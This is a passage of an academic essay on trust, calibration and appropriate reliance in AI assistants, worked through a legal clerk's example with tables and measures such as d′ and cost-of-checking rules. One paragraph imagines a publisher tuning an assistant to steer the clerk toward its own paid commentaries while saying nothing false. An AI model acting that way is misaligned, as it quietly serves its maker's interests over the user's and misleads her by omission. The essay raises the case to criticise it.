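Another response is to accept that trust needs an agent and to look for one behind the machine. Philip Nickel comes close to this. As Viehoff describes his view, a doctor trusts a diagnostic tool when she gives it discretion over something of value and expects it to serve its purpose, but she should blame its designer if it fails. Viehoff thinks defenders of the agent-centred view have a good reply, which is that if the designer is the one who can betray the doctor, she trusted the designer rather than the tool.

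Ryan agrees that people can trust developers. Buechner and Tavani, who think that people can trust a network of humans and AI systems, give the example of an auction on eBay. Ryan replies that users only rely on the website and its algorithms, and that they trust the company, or the people who work there, to deal fairly with them and act against fraud. *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023), a reply to Simion and Kelp, combines reliance and trust by requiring a trustworthy AI to consist of reliable technology with trustworthy agents around it.

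Trust in developers covers some of what the clerk depends on. She may trust the company to test its assistant before selling it, to say where it performs badly, and to announce when it replaces the model, because people can commit themselves to doing these things. But she cannot easily trust the company for the truth of a particular answer, because nobody there has asserted it. An honest and conscientious developer may still sell an assistant that is often wrong about recent rulings. If the developer says so, it has done what she trusted it to do, but she still has to look up the rulings.

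*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) distinguishes two types of trust that users may place in an assistant, its developers or both. Competence trust concerns whether the assistant can do what it is supposed to do. Alignment trust concerns whether the assistant, its developers or both have the right motives. Agent-centred philosophers would object to attributing motives to the assistant, but they could accept the question about developers. Anyone can ask whether the assistant's behaviour serves the user's interests.

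Someone who asks only whether an assistant is competent can miss other ways it fails its users. The clerk's assistant might belong to a legal publisher that has adjusted it to cite the publisher's own commentaries whenever possible. Each statement it makes about settled law may be correct, so her checks would find nothing wrong. But she would read and pay for more of those commentaries than she needs, and might never hear of a better book. Pritchard describes a car salesman who says nothing false but leaves a customer's obvious misunderstanding uncorrected. An assistant can fail a user in the same way, and counting its false statements would not reveal the failure.

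Good motives are not sufficient either. A developer with no commercial stake in the answers might care about the clerk's interests and still produce an assistant that invents cases. The clerk needs the assistant to be both competent and aligned with her interests, and each requires different evidence. She can assess its competence by checking a run of its answers. To assess its alignment, she would have to know how the developer makes its money and what it has trained the assistant to favour, which outsiders can rarely observe in full.

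### What depends on the answer

In *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Ferrario (2025) tries to avoid the dispute by starting from reliance. He takes his definition of reliance from Sanford Goldberg, who applies it to people, artefacts and natural processes. Ferrario then treats trust as a quantity that every instance of reliance has. Trust rises as the user spends less effort monitoring the system or becomes more confident that it will succeed.

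Ferrario's example is Bob, a lung specialist who uses AI to look for signs of COVID-19 in X-rays. Bob accepts the system's correct predictions and rejects its wrong ones as successfully as his colleagues do, but to do so he studies the documentation, asks for second opinions and has an engineer build him a special interface. On Ferrario's account, Bob relies on the system as appropriately as they do but trusts it less. If the hospital required everyone to carry out the same checks, Bob's trust could still grow as he became more confident.

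Ferrario's quantitative approach gives researchers something they can try to measure without deciding whether machines can have goodwill. It also departs from what many philosophers mean by trust. Ferrario's account implies that Nguyen's walker on the muddy field trusts the ground a little, while Nguyen's implies that the walker does not trust it at all. Ferrario expects that some scholars will always want an account of trust in AI modelled on trust between people, and he says the quantitative approach has not yet been systematically tested with empirical data.

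Viehoff thinks the choice depends partly on which concept of trust would be most useful. He finds no decisive advantage for either side, provided everyone understands and consistently uses the same concept. Critics worry that people will talk of trusting AI in Nguyen's undemanding sense and still expect goodwill or responsibility from it. Viehoff replies that this confusion may be less common than they suppose, and cites research in which people who assessed AI in terms of trust were no more likely to hold it fully morally responsible.

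Viehoff also sees a cost in reserving trust for people. Giubilini points out that if AI is only a tool, nobody can distrust it either. Viehoff thinks people need to be able to distrust technology that is hard to understand and comes from large companies whose aims may differ from theirs, since deciding not to rely on it expresses much less. This is a fair point about public debate, but the loss may be smaller than it sounds. A critic can still say that a system is unreliable and that she distrusts the company selling it. That is often more useful, because people then learn what has gone wrong and who should fix it.

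The clerk can decide whether to use an answer without settling whether an AI system can be trusted or only relied on. Pritchard points out that trusting a person and trusting an object both involve reliance, and that either kind of trust is appropriate only if the reliance is. If two clerks have the same record of checks and use the same answer, calling it trust cannot make one clerk better justified than the other.

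The dispute matters more for blame. If the assistant invents a case and the clerk's firm submits it to a court, Simion and Kelp can say that the assistant failed in its obligations. But a heart that stops pumping fails in its obligations too, and no one holds it morally responsible. Nickel allows trust in the machine but blames its designer. Ryan fears that companies will use talk of trustworthy AI to shift responsibility onto their products. He denies that developers should escape responsibility because a system that learns can act in ways they did not foresee. Even if he is right, the clerk may share the blame for not looking up the case, and so may the firm if it gave her no time to.

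On Baier's and Jones's accounts, motives matter to trust even when performance is perfect. For someone who only wants to rely, motives matter as evidence of how long good performance will last and where it might stop. Potter's employer is dependable while the sanctions remain in force, but his staff would be wise to reconsider relying on him if the law changed. Similarly, a developer that tells users about its assistant's weaknesses only because a regulator requires it may be a good source of information until the rule is repealed.

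Trust between people can also go beyond the evidence in ways that are hard to justify for a machine. Onora O'Neill, whom Ryan quotes, observes that people sometimes trust those with an indifferent record, as they may have to when making peace after a conflict. A friend may be hurt to learn that someone has checked up on him. If the agent-centred philosophers are right, the clerk doesn't owe her assistant the benefit of the doubt, and she doesn't wrong it by looking up every case it cites.

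## Warrant as trust that matches and follows capability

Psychologists and engineers who study automated machinery try to explain why operators follow automatic systems that are wrong and ignore ones that are right. They have mostly left aside whether a machine can deserve the kind of trust people give a friend. In 1987 Bonnie Muir presented a model for calibrating people's trust in decision aids, or matching it to what the aids can do. Much of the later research on trust in AI builds on this idea, and many AI researchers treat calibrated trust as the standard that reliance has to meet.

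### Too much trust and too little

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished two mistakes that operators make. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped. They also described abuse, which occurs when designers and managers automate a task without enough thought for how people will perform when working with the machine. Abuse can encourage both misuse and disuse. A law firm that gave its clerk an AI assistant and then halved her research time would push her towards misuse.

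Disuse often begins with false alarms, which Parasuraman and Riley trace to designers who forget how rare the danger is. Suppose a smoke alarm gives the right signal on 99 nights in 100, whether or not there is a fire, and a fire breaks out on one night in 10,000. Over 10,000 nights, the alarm will sound falsely about 100 times and will probably detect the one real fire. When it sounds, then, the chance of a fire is about 1 per cent. People who stop getting out of bed for it are right that nearly all its alarms are false, but they may be badly hurt or killed if there is a fire.

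Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, combined this work with research on trust between people. They define trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone achieve her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. Their example of too much trust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automatic navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of too little trust comes from paper mills, where some operators undermined the benefits of automated controllers by rejecting them.

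On the calibration view, trust failed to match the machine's capability in both cases. The view is appealing partly because it also counts needless refusal as a failure. If the clerk read about invented citations and stopped using her assistant, she would make three times as many errors as by accepting every answer. The view also explains why developers should not simply try to increase trust in their products. Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust, and they suggest that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes serve people better because they can understand its limits.

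People's behaviour does not always show how much they trust a machine. Lee and See point out that workload, time pressure and self-confidence also affect reliance. Shoshana Zuboff, whose research is the source of the paper-mill case, quotes a plant operator who used to judge a boiler by its sounds and the colour of its fire, and who felt uncomfortable working away from them. Someone in that position might reject a controller because they had lost their old ways of checking on the plant, rather than because they thought poorly of the controller.

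### How closely trust can match

Suppose for now that the clerk's trust is the percentage of answers she expects to be right. If she expects 90 per cent of all answers to be right, her trust is perfectly calibrated to the assistant's overall accuracy. The table compares her with two other clerks whose trust also averages 90 per cent.

| | Settled law (80 questions) | Recent rulings (20 questions) | Average over all 100 |
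|---|---|---|---|
| **Assistant's accuracy** | 97.5% | 60% | 90% |
| **Clerk with uniform trust** | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| **Clerk who is a little warier of recent rulings** | 92% | 82% | 90% |
| **Clerk whose trust matches on both** | 97.5% | 60% | 90% |

The clerk who trusts all answers equally trusts those on settled law 7.5 points too little and those on recent rulings 30 points too much. She expects 8 errors on settled law and 2 on recent rulings, but the true numbers are 2 and 8. If she had time to check only some of the answers, she would have no reason to start with the recent rulings.

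She lacks functional specificity, the degree to which trust attaches to a system's separate functions and not just the system as a whole. The warier clerk has some, because she treats the two kinds of question differently, but her trust has poor resolution. Resolution is how precisely differences in trust reflect differences in capability. The assistant's accuracy differs by 37.5 points between the two kinds of question, but her trust differs by only 10. She still expects fewer than 4 errors on recent rulings.

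People's trust can be functionally specific when a machine's functions are visibly separate. Lee and See describe experiments in which a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. A chatbot makes this harder because it answers every kind of question in the same window, so the clerk has to work out where one function ends and another begins.

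Temporal specificity is the degree to which trust follows changes in capability over time, including changes caused by the situation. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* may have trusted their navigation system about as much as its long-run record deserved, but that trust was badly wrong for the 24 hours that mattered.

Trust usually lags behind such changes. Lee had earlier found, with Neville Moray, that a first-order differential equation could describe how operators' trust changed after a fault, and a model of this kind accounted for 60 to 86 per cent of the variance in their reliance. The simplest equation of this type is

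dT/dt = (C − T) / τ

where T is trust, C is capability and τ is a time constant that determines how quickly trust catches up. Suppose the assistant's accuracy fell overnight from 90 to 60 per cent and the clerk's time constant was ten working days. After ten days she would still expect about 71 per cent of the answers to be right, and after twenty days about 64 per cent. Even this is optimistic, since it assumes that evidence of the change reaches her steadily, and she learns only of errors that somebody uncovers.

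A generally trusting person can still be well calibrated. In an experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4 per cent of an automated system's failures when its reliability was constant, compared with 18.7 per cent for low scorers. The result was unexpected and comes from a single study, but Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do.

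### Trust in a contract

If trust should attach to separate functions, someone has to say what those functions are. Jacovi and colleagues do this with the idea of a contract, the stated expectation that a person trusts a model to meet. They think that all trust in AI is trust in some contract, and that discussing whether people trust a model is useful only once the contract is explicit.

They illustrate this with a model that chooses between two answers and is right half the time, like a coin toss. Suppose an explanation of how the model works shows that it is much more likely to be right about some kinds of case than others. A user who can recognise those cases now knows when to trust the model to be correct, although its accuracy has not changed. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trust in a model's correctness is trust that the user has access to the patterns separating its right answers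 from its wrong ones. The clerk with uniform trust has no such access, although her assistant is right far more often than the coin-toss model.

A contract can cover something other than overall accuracy. If the clerk's assistant cited only real cases but often misstated what the courts decided in them, she could trust it for references but not for summaries. Other contracts might concern privacy or equal treatment. Jacovi and colleagues want developers to state which contracts their models meet, because users may otherwise assume one the developer never intended.

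They also use contracts to answer Robert Hoffman, who argues that trust cannot be a single point on a scale. Hoffman is sure that his word processor will handle simple documents well and equally sure that it will crash on long ones. On their view, he has a separate attitude towards each of two contracts, and each attitude can be warranted or unwarranted independently of the other.

### Whether trust follows capability

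Trust can match capability by coincidence. Suppose two clerks both correctly expect 90 per cent of an AI assistant's answers to be right. One checks five randomly chosen answers a week against the law reports. The other has never checked any, and trusts the assistant because it has an elegant interface and writes well.

Jacovi and colleagues would call only the checking clerk's trust warranted. In their view, a person's trust in a model is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the model's ability to keep the contract could change the trust. Someone who trusts a model for its interface would go on trusting it if its predictions got worse. They accept that good interfaces and good models tend to occur together, because a developer with a large budget can pay for both, but the interface does not make the predictions accurate. They cite a study in which an interface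 increased doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly increasing the doctors' accuracy.

They propose a test in which a researcher measures a person's trust, changes the model's actual trustworthiness, and measures the trust again. Suppose someone secretly replaces the assistant with one that writes just as well but is right only 60 per cent of the time on every kind of question. The clerk who checks the answers used to find about one error every two weeks and will now find about four. The chance that she finds no more than one error in her next ten checks is under 5 per cent, so she will probably notice the change and lower her trust.

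After the replacement, the clerk who likes the interface sees the same screen and the same confident prose, so she still expects 90 per cent of the answers to be right. By this test, her trust was unwarranted even before the replacement, although it exactly matched the assistant's accuracy. Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge that such trust does no harm while the model remains trustworthy. The danger is that it depends on a cue other than the model's ability, and that cue may be absent or misleading in another situation.

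*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* calls trust appropriate if it matches the system's actual trustworthiness, whether or not it is warranted in this sense. The review gives the example of a shopping website whose polished design leads a visitor to trust its content without much evidence about the products. If the website happens to be that trustworthy, the visitor's trust is appropriate but not warranted.

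Trust can also follow capability without matching it. A clerk who checks answers but ignores small mistakes might expect 98 per cent of the original assistant's answers to be right and 70 per cent of the replacement's. Her estimate falls when the assistant is replaced, but both estimates are 8 to 10 points too high. Someone who accepts the calibration view therefore has reason to want trust that both matches capability and follows it.

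### Whether the causal condition is too weak

Jacovi and colleagues require only that it be theoretically possible to change a person's trust by changing what the model can do. Read literally, almost everyone meets this requirement. Even the clerk who likes the interface would stop trusting the assistant if its answers had nothing to do with her legal questions. To exclude her, the test has to specify what kind of change the person should respond to. For a language model, the obvious choice is to replace it with a less accurate but equally fluent one, since users are most likely to miss that change.

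A very slight response would also satisfy the definition. If a clerk's trust fell from 90 to 89 per cent when the assistant's accuracy fell to 60 per cent, the accuracy would have affected her trust, but far too little to protect her. The test suits this case better than the definition does, because Jacovi and colleagues treat the size of the change as a sign of how much of the trust is warranted.

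But a larger change in trust is not always better. Lee and See report some evidence that trust collapses once reliability falls below a threshold, which researchers have put anywhere from 90 to 60 per cent. They also note that trust depends heavily on a system's worst behaviour. A clerk who abandoned the assistant when its accuracy fell from 90 to 88 per cent would be responding strongly to its capability, but she would be giving up a tool that was still much more accurate than she is alone.

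A better condition would require trust to change by the right amount. Let T(c) be the trust the clerk would have if the assistant's accuracy were c. Her trust matches the assistant's accuracy if T(90) = 90, and accuracy is a cause of her trust if T(c) differs from T(90) for some other c. The calibration view seems to require that T(c) stay close to c at every level of accuracy the assistant might realistically have, which is stronger than both conditions together. This requirement extends Lee and See's idea of resolution from the capabilities a system has to those it could easily have had.

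### Whether the causal condition is too strong

Most people who use an AI system will never test it themselves. Suppose a bar association tests the clerk's assistant thoroughly and publishes separate results for settled law and recent rulings. The clerk reads them and adjusts her trust to match. If someone then secretly replaces the assistant, her trust will not change until the association tests again. By the replacement test her trust is unwarranted, although she has better evidence than she could have collected on her own.

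Jacovi and colleagues do not want to exclude her, since they count expert opinion among the sources of warranted trust and compare it to trusting a doctor who graduated from an institution known for rigorous examinations. Their definition can include her, because if the assistant had been less accurate when the association tested it, the published results would have been worse and she would have trusted it less. But whether her trust is warranted then depends on whether we imagine the change before or after the test, and their definition leaves the timing unspecified.

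The same difficulty affects a clerk who checked a hundred answers herself last year and has since stopped checking. She came to trust the assistant because it was accurate, but her trust no longer follows its accuracy. But if warrant required every user to keep checking, most trust in Nguyen's sense would be unwarranted. A more reasonable condition is that somebody would detect an important change and tell users in time. The clerk who relies on the bar association would meet this condition if the association repeated its tests whenever the developer replaced the model.

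This condition would also distinguish good reputations from bad ones. Lee and See describe a study in which people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms. Gossip that understated the rate of false alarms counteracted this effect, even though the alarm's performance had not produced the gossip. Reputation can support warranted trust when it traces back to people who have examined how the system performs and would have said something different if it had performed differently.

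Trust based on the developer's reputation is a harder case. Jacovi and colleagues classify it as trust between people by proxy, and they consider it ill-defined to ask whether such trust is warranted. This leaves a large gap, because many people choose a new product based on its maker's earlier ones. A developer's record of careful work is some evidence that its new assistant is accurate, even though the new assistant's accuracy cannot have produced that record. Similarly, a falling barometer is a good sign of rain even though the rain doesn't make it fall, because low pressure causes both. It would be odd to call an expectation of rain unwarranted because it came from a barometer.

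The interface is a sign of the same kind, since the developer's budget helps pay for both the interface and the model. It is a much weaker sign than a record of careful work, but the causal condition excludes it for a reason that would also exclude the barometer. The condition is therefore too strong as a general account of good evidence. It makes more sense as a precaution for AI products, because a developer can replace a model overnight without changing anything else the user sees, whereas nobody can change the weather while holding the barometer steady.

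### Whether trust and capability share a scale

The idea that trust should equal trustworthiness assumes that both can be measured in the same units. Researchers often ask people to rate their trust on a questionnaire. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* found that about 40 per cent of the 65 papers it covered treated trust as a belief and compared it with the system's capabilities, usually by varying the system's reliability and seeing how the ratings changed. One group of researchers gave participants systems that were 60, 70, 80 or 90 per cent reliable.

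Such experiments can show whether trust rises with a system's reliability, but not whether it matches that reliability. If a participant rates her trust at 5 out of 7, the questionnaire provides no way to tell whether that is the right rating for a system that is 90 per cent reliable. The review acknowledges that a person might have low trust in a nearly perfect system and slightly more in a perfect one, so that her trust moves in the right direction but remains far too low.

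Researchers can avoid the problem by asking how many answers out of 100 a person expects to be right, as in the example of the clerk. Her expectation and the assistant's accuracy are then both percentages. But this treats trust as a forecast, which on many accounts it is not. Nguyen's unquestioning attitude comes in degrees, but they don't correspond to percentages of accuracy. How readily the clerk should accept answers from a source that is right 97.5 per cent of the time depends on how serious a mistake would be and how long it takes to check. She might reasonably stop questioning the assistant when preparing for a quiz but not when drafting a court brief.

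Capability also takes more than one number to describe. The smoke alarm gives the right signal on 99 per cent of nights, but only about 1 per cent of its alarms signal a real fire. Accuracy can also be a poor measure of how useful a system is. Lee and See report that a large but constant error damages trust less than a small, unpredictable one, which is often sensible. If the assistant always gave time limits exactly one year too long, every answer would be wrong, but a clerk who knew this could subtract a year from each and rely on the result.

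Stating a contract helps settle which number matters, though someone still has to choose the contract. The assistant got two of 80 questions wrong, so it breaks the contract "answers every question about settled law correctly" but keeps "answers at least 95 per cent of them correctly". The result also depends on which questions count as a fair sample of settled law, and a fair sample is much harder to choose for a general-purpose chatbot.

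Even when the clerk's trust perfectly matches the assistant's capability, whether she should rely on an answer also depends on her alternatives. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) traces misuse and disuse partly to mistakes about the alternatives. Operators may not realise that they can choose between automation and doing a task manually, or they may misjudge how useful each option would be. Suppose the clerk correctly believes that the assistant is right about recent rulings 60 per cent of the time. If she can look up a ruling in two minutes, she would usually be foolish to copy the assistant's answer instead. If she knows nothing about the ruling and has to tell a colleague at once which way it probably went, the assistant's answer may be the best she can offer.

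## Warrant judged by the decisions that reliance produces

Two clerks can correctly estimate how reliable an assistant is and still use its answers differently. One might copy every answer, while the other rejects those that look wrong to her. Many researchers who study people working with AI therefore judge reliance by the decisions it leads to. They consider a user's reliance appropriate when she accepts the system's right answers and rejects its wrong ones.

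This view has several strengths. People consult an assistant to get better answers, so a well-calibrated user gains little from her estimate if she uses it poorly. Researchers can observe whether someone changed her answer without first defining trust or choosing units for it. They also compare the result with what she would have done alone, which accounts for at least one of her alternatives.

The view also explains why more reliance is not always better. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that someone who accepts all of an AI's advice can never do better than the AI alone, even if she knows things it gets wrong.

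### Two ratios

Schemmer and colleagues have each participant answer a question, see the AI's advice, and then answer again. They calculate two ratios from the questions on which exactly one of the two was right at first:

- Relative AI reliance is the number of times the person changed a wrong answer to the AI's right one, divided by the number of times she was wrong at first and the AI was right.
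- Relative self-reliance is the number of times she kept her right answer against the AI's wrong one, divided by the number of times she was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and a perfect user would get 1 on each. The clerk can calculate hers if she answers all 100 questions before looking at the assistant's answers. The table shows how often she and the assistant are right, with a weaker assistant for comparison.

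| | Original assistant | Weaker assistant |
|---|---|---|
| **Both right** | 64 | 42 |
| **Only the clerk right** | 6 | 28 |
| **Only the assistant right** | 26 | 18 |
| **Neither right** | 4 | 12 |
| **Right answers if she ignores the assistant** | 70 | 70 |
| **Right answers if she accepts everything** | 90 | 60 |

If she accepts everything from the original assistant, she switches in all 26 cases where switching helps and in all 6 where it hurts, so her relative AI reliance is 1 and her relative self-reliance is 0. If she instead switches in 20 of the 26 cases and does not switch in 5 of the 6, her ratios are 0.77 and 0.83.

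Schemmer and colleagues leave out the questions on which the person and the AI agree because nobody can tell whose judgement the final answer reflects. Suppose a clerk never opens the assistant, but her answers match 64 of its 90 right answers and at most 4 of its 10 wrong ones. A researcher who counted every match as acceptance would wrongly conclude that she was quite good at telling the assistant's right answers from its wrong ones. Her two ratios, 0 and 1, show that she never switched to the assistant's answer.

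Not all researchers measure reliance this way. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three competing views of appropriate reliance and no agreement on how to measure it. Even researchers who record one figure for how people treat right advice and another for how they treat wrong advice may add the two, divide one by the other or, like Schemmer and colleagues, keep them as a pair.

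### When accepting everything works best

The selective clerk gets 64 + 20 + 5 = 89 questions right, one fewer than if she had copied every answer, even though she seems to be doing what the decision-based view recommends. She kept 5 of her own right answers but rejected 6 of the assistant's. Because the assistant is so often right when they disagree, she can reject very few of its right answers and still do better than by copying. If she holds firm in 5 of the 6 cases where she is right, she has to switch in at least 22 of the 26 where the assistant is right to do better than 90.

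If she accepts everything the weaker assistant says, she gets 60 answers right, 10 fewer than she would get alone. If she is still as selective as before, she keeps about 23 of the 28 answers that only she got right and gains about 14 of the 18 that only the assistant got right. With the 42 that both got right, she has about 79 right answers, more than either would get alone.

Her final score therefore depends on the assistant as well as on how she uses it. Her ratios are the same with both assistants, but her selectivity gives her one fewer right answer than the copier with the first and 19 more with the second. A firm that judged its clerks by their results would have a reason to prefer her to the copier only if it used the second, worse assistant.

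Researchers who judge reliance by its results also disagree about which result to require. Talone, whom Schemmer and colleagues cite, calls reliance appropriate when it is the pattern most likely to maximize joint performance. By that test, copying everything from the original assistant is better than being selective in this way. Schemmer and colleagues instead call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either alone. Neither clerk meets that condition with the original assistant, since the higher of their scores, 90, only equals the assistant's own. Outperforming both is a reasonable target for someone designing a system, but a demanding standard of warrant. A clerk whose score rose from 70 to 89 would fail it, although relying on the assistant left her much better off.

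The clerk can get more than 90 right without spotting individual mistakes. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors, which follow no pattern a person could identify, from systematic ones. If all the errors were random, the best policy would be to accept everything from an AI that is more accurate than the user and nothing from one that is less accurate. The original assistant's errors are partly systematic, because 8 of the 10 concern recent rulings. Suppose that recent rulings also account for 5 of the 6 questions that only the clerk gets right and 3 of the 26 that only the assistant gets right. She then gets 14 of the 20 questions on recent rulings right, compared with the assistant's 12. If she accepts its answers on settled law and keeps her own on recent rulings, she gets 78 + 14 = 92 right.

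Under this policy she still makes one mistake she would not have made alone, when she gives up a right answer on settled law for the assistant's wrong one. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes outcome-graded from strategy-graded reliance, and whether the mistake counts against her depends on which is used. She over-relied if graded by outcome, because the answer she accepted was wrong, but she relied appropriately if graded by strategy, because switching was the better bet given what she could have known. Strategy is the better guide to warrant, since nobody can choose to reject the assistant's answers only when they are wrong. But following a good strategy doesn't show that she has good grounds of her own, because she might follow it out of superstition.

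### Readiness to accept and discrimination

A clerk can accept fewer of an assistant's wrong answers by becoming less willing to accept its answers in general, or by getting better at telling which ones are wrong. The first approach also makes her reject more right answers.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists originally used to study how people detect faint signals, separates the two. Suppose the clerk now reads each of the assistant's answers without answering first, as most people do with a chatbot, and either uses it or looks the question up. Each answer gives her some impression of how sound it is, and she accepts those that seem sound enough. Right answers tend to make a better impression than wrong ones, but the two overlap. Her discrimination, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the average impression that right answers make and the average impression that wrong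 ones make, measured in standard deviations. Researchers calculate it as

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

where z converts a share into a position on a normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. If the clerk accepts right and wrong answers equally often, d′ is 0.

Suppose she starts by accepting 95 per cent of right answers and 85 per cent of wrong ones. Her firm then warns everyone that AI makes mistakes, and later replaces the warning with links to the source of each claim. The table gives invented acceptance rates for each stage, and the last two columns show the results for 1,000 answers, 900 of which are right.

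| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | Right answers she looks up | Wrong answers she looks up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At first** | 95% | 85% | 0.61 | 45 | 15 |
| **After the warning** | 80% | 60% | 0.59 | 180 | 40 |
| **With checkable sources** | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | 90 | 70 |

The warning makes the clerk reject 25 more wrong answers, but also 135 more right ones. She is more doubtful but no better at telling which answers to doubt. With checkable sources, she rejects far more wrong answers and fewer right ones than she did after the warning.

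Fok and Weld explain why sources might help in this way. If an AI tells someone that a maze has a way through, she can confirm it only by solving the maze. If the AI also draws the path, she can trace it in a few seconds. A link to a judgment can likewise let the clerk check the AI's answer quickly if the passage she needs is short and clear. A list of the words that most influenced the answer would show her something about how the AI reached it, but would seldom help her check whether it was right.

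If looking up an answer takes two minutes and always gives the right result, the warning leads the clerk to spend 320 more minutes to catch 25 more errors, or about 13 minutes for each. The warning is still worthwhile if an error would take longer than that to fix. The best level of readiness depends on such trade-offs, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains for automated aids in general. With checkable sources, she spends under 4 minutes for each error she catches beyond those she caught at the start, not counting the time it takes to open the links.

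The conclusion that the warning did not help the clerk tell right advice from wrong depends partly on the choice of measure. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) divides the acceptance rate for right advice by the rate for wrong advice, so that 1 means no discrimination. The clerk's ratio rises from 1.12 to 1.33 after the warning, which suggests that her discrimination improved. But her rejection rate for wrong advice divided by her rejection rate for right advice falls from 3 to 2, which suggests that it declined. On the signal detection model, both ratios change simply because she has become harder to satisfy, so d′ is the better measure if the model is roughly correct. Under this model, the impressions made by right and wrong answers follow normal curves with the same spread, and researchers would need more data than two acceptance rates to test that.

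The formula also fails for a clerk who accepts everything, because z(100%) is infinite. A common correction adds a half to the number of answers accepted and one to the total. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction to measure how well people can tell AI teammates from human ones. But with 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, it gives a clerk who accepts everything a d′ of 0.85, although she does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The correction moves the rate for wrong answers further from 100 per cent because there are fewer of them. With 50 of each, her d′ would be 0.

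Separating discrimination from readiness can change how we interpret an experiment. Schemmer and colleagues asked people to spot fake hotel reviews, choosing the reviews so that the AI was right about half of them. Participants who saw the AI's advice without explanations had a relative self-reliance of about 72 per cent and a relative AI reliance of about 30 per cent. They therefore switched to wrong advice about 28 per cent of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice. Schemmer and colleagues took the 72 per cent to show that people could recognise wrong advice, but these averages give a d′ of only about 0.04. The participants seem to have mostly kept their own answers whether the AI was right or not.

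Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found a similar reluctance in ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, they adopted its answer 34 per cent of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own answer 80 per cent of the time. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.43. In every 100 cases, there were about 21 disagreements in which the AI was right and 13 in which it was wrong. People gained about 7 right answers and lost between 2 and 3, whereas accepting everything would have gained 21 and lost 13. They would have done better by accepting more, even without getting better at telling when the AI was right. Most of these systems classified images, reviews or records, so the reluctance may not extend to chatbots that answer in fluent prose.

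Berger and colleagues also tested a procedure that does not require anyone to judge the AI's advice. A person and the AI answer separately, and if their answers differ, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. This produced more right answers than giving people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall, although it needed a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases. It would not suit the clerk's firm. If a second clerk answered about 70 per cent of the disputed questions correctly, the firm would get about 86 right answers, fewer than by copying the original assistant's answers.

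### When a check is worth its cost

The ratios cover only the choice between the assistant's answer and the clerk's own, but she can usually look the question up too. She should rely on an answer without checking only if the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by the harm the error would do, is less than the burden of a check that would catch it.

Suppose a check takes two minutes, always catches an error and gives her the right answer, and an uncaught error takes thirty minutes to fix. On settled law the chance of error is 2.5 per cent, so she loses an average of 0.75 minutes per unchecked answer and should not check. On recent rulings the chance is 40 per cent and the average loss is 12 minutes, so she should check. Under this policy, she spends 40 minutes checking recent rulings and 60 minutes fixing the two errors on settled law, 100 minutes in all. She would spend 300 minutes if she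 checked nothing and 200 if she checked everything.

A clerk who knew only that the assistant was right 90 per cent of the time would expect to lose an average of 3 minutes on each answer she left unchecked. She would therefore check all 100 answers and spend twice as long as she needed to. On the calibration view, her uniform trust is a poor match for the assistant's abilities, and the checking rule measures how much time she loses as a result.

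The rule also shows why the same clerk can reasonably treat the same answer differently on different days. If a check takes two minutes, she should leave an answer on settled law unchecked when an error would waste less than 80 minutes, and an answer on a recent ruling unchecked when an error would waste less than 5. She can work out a policy for each kind of question and task instead of repeating the calculation every time. She can then stop questioning the answers it leaves unchecked, and her lack of doubt about them will be part of a sensible policy.

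Real checks miss some errors, and a clerk who finds an error still has to correct it. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, give a more general rule. In their model, the net benefit of checking is

(chance of error) × (chance the check finds it) × [(chance of then getting it right) × (cost of an error) − (cost of redoing the work)] − (cost of the check)

Suppose the clerk's two-minute check finds 80 per cent of errors, and redoing a question takes ten minutes and gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time. If an error still wastes thirty minutes, checking an answer about a recent ruling saves her about three and a half minutes on average, and checking one about settled law loses her more than one and a half. If redoing the question took half an hour, she would have no reason to check even if checking took no time, because she would lose more time on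 average by correcting an error than by leaving it.

Time also limits how much a person can check. *PA-User* (2026) describes a simulated user who can accept an item, verify it or discard it, and whose effort is limited, so each check leaves less for the others. When nothing is at stake, this user always accepts. If the clerk had only twenty minutes for all 100 questions, she could make ten checks, and she should use them on the recent rulings where an error would do the most damage.

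The rule assumes that the person who decides whether to check also bears the consequences of an error. Huang and colleagues model workers who do not bear them. Suppose that after a mistake on settled law, the clerk would lose twenty minutes to rewriting but her firm would lose ten hours. She loses half a minute on average per unchecked answer, so she saves time by skipping the two-minute check. The firm loses fifteen minutes on average, so it would want her to check. The clerk has made no mistake in reasoning, and better calibration would not change her decision.

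In their model, a small difference in how well two workers detect errors may lead one to check the AI's work and the other to hand the task over without checking. Some employers end up worse off as a result, even when the AI raises the basic rate of success. These are mathematical results about ideal workers, but they raise a problem for judging warrant by decisions, because the clerk's reliance may be warranted by her own interests but not by those of her firm or its clients. The clients' interests should presumably count most when they have paid for accurate advice.

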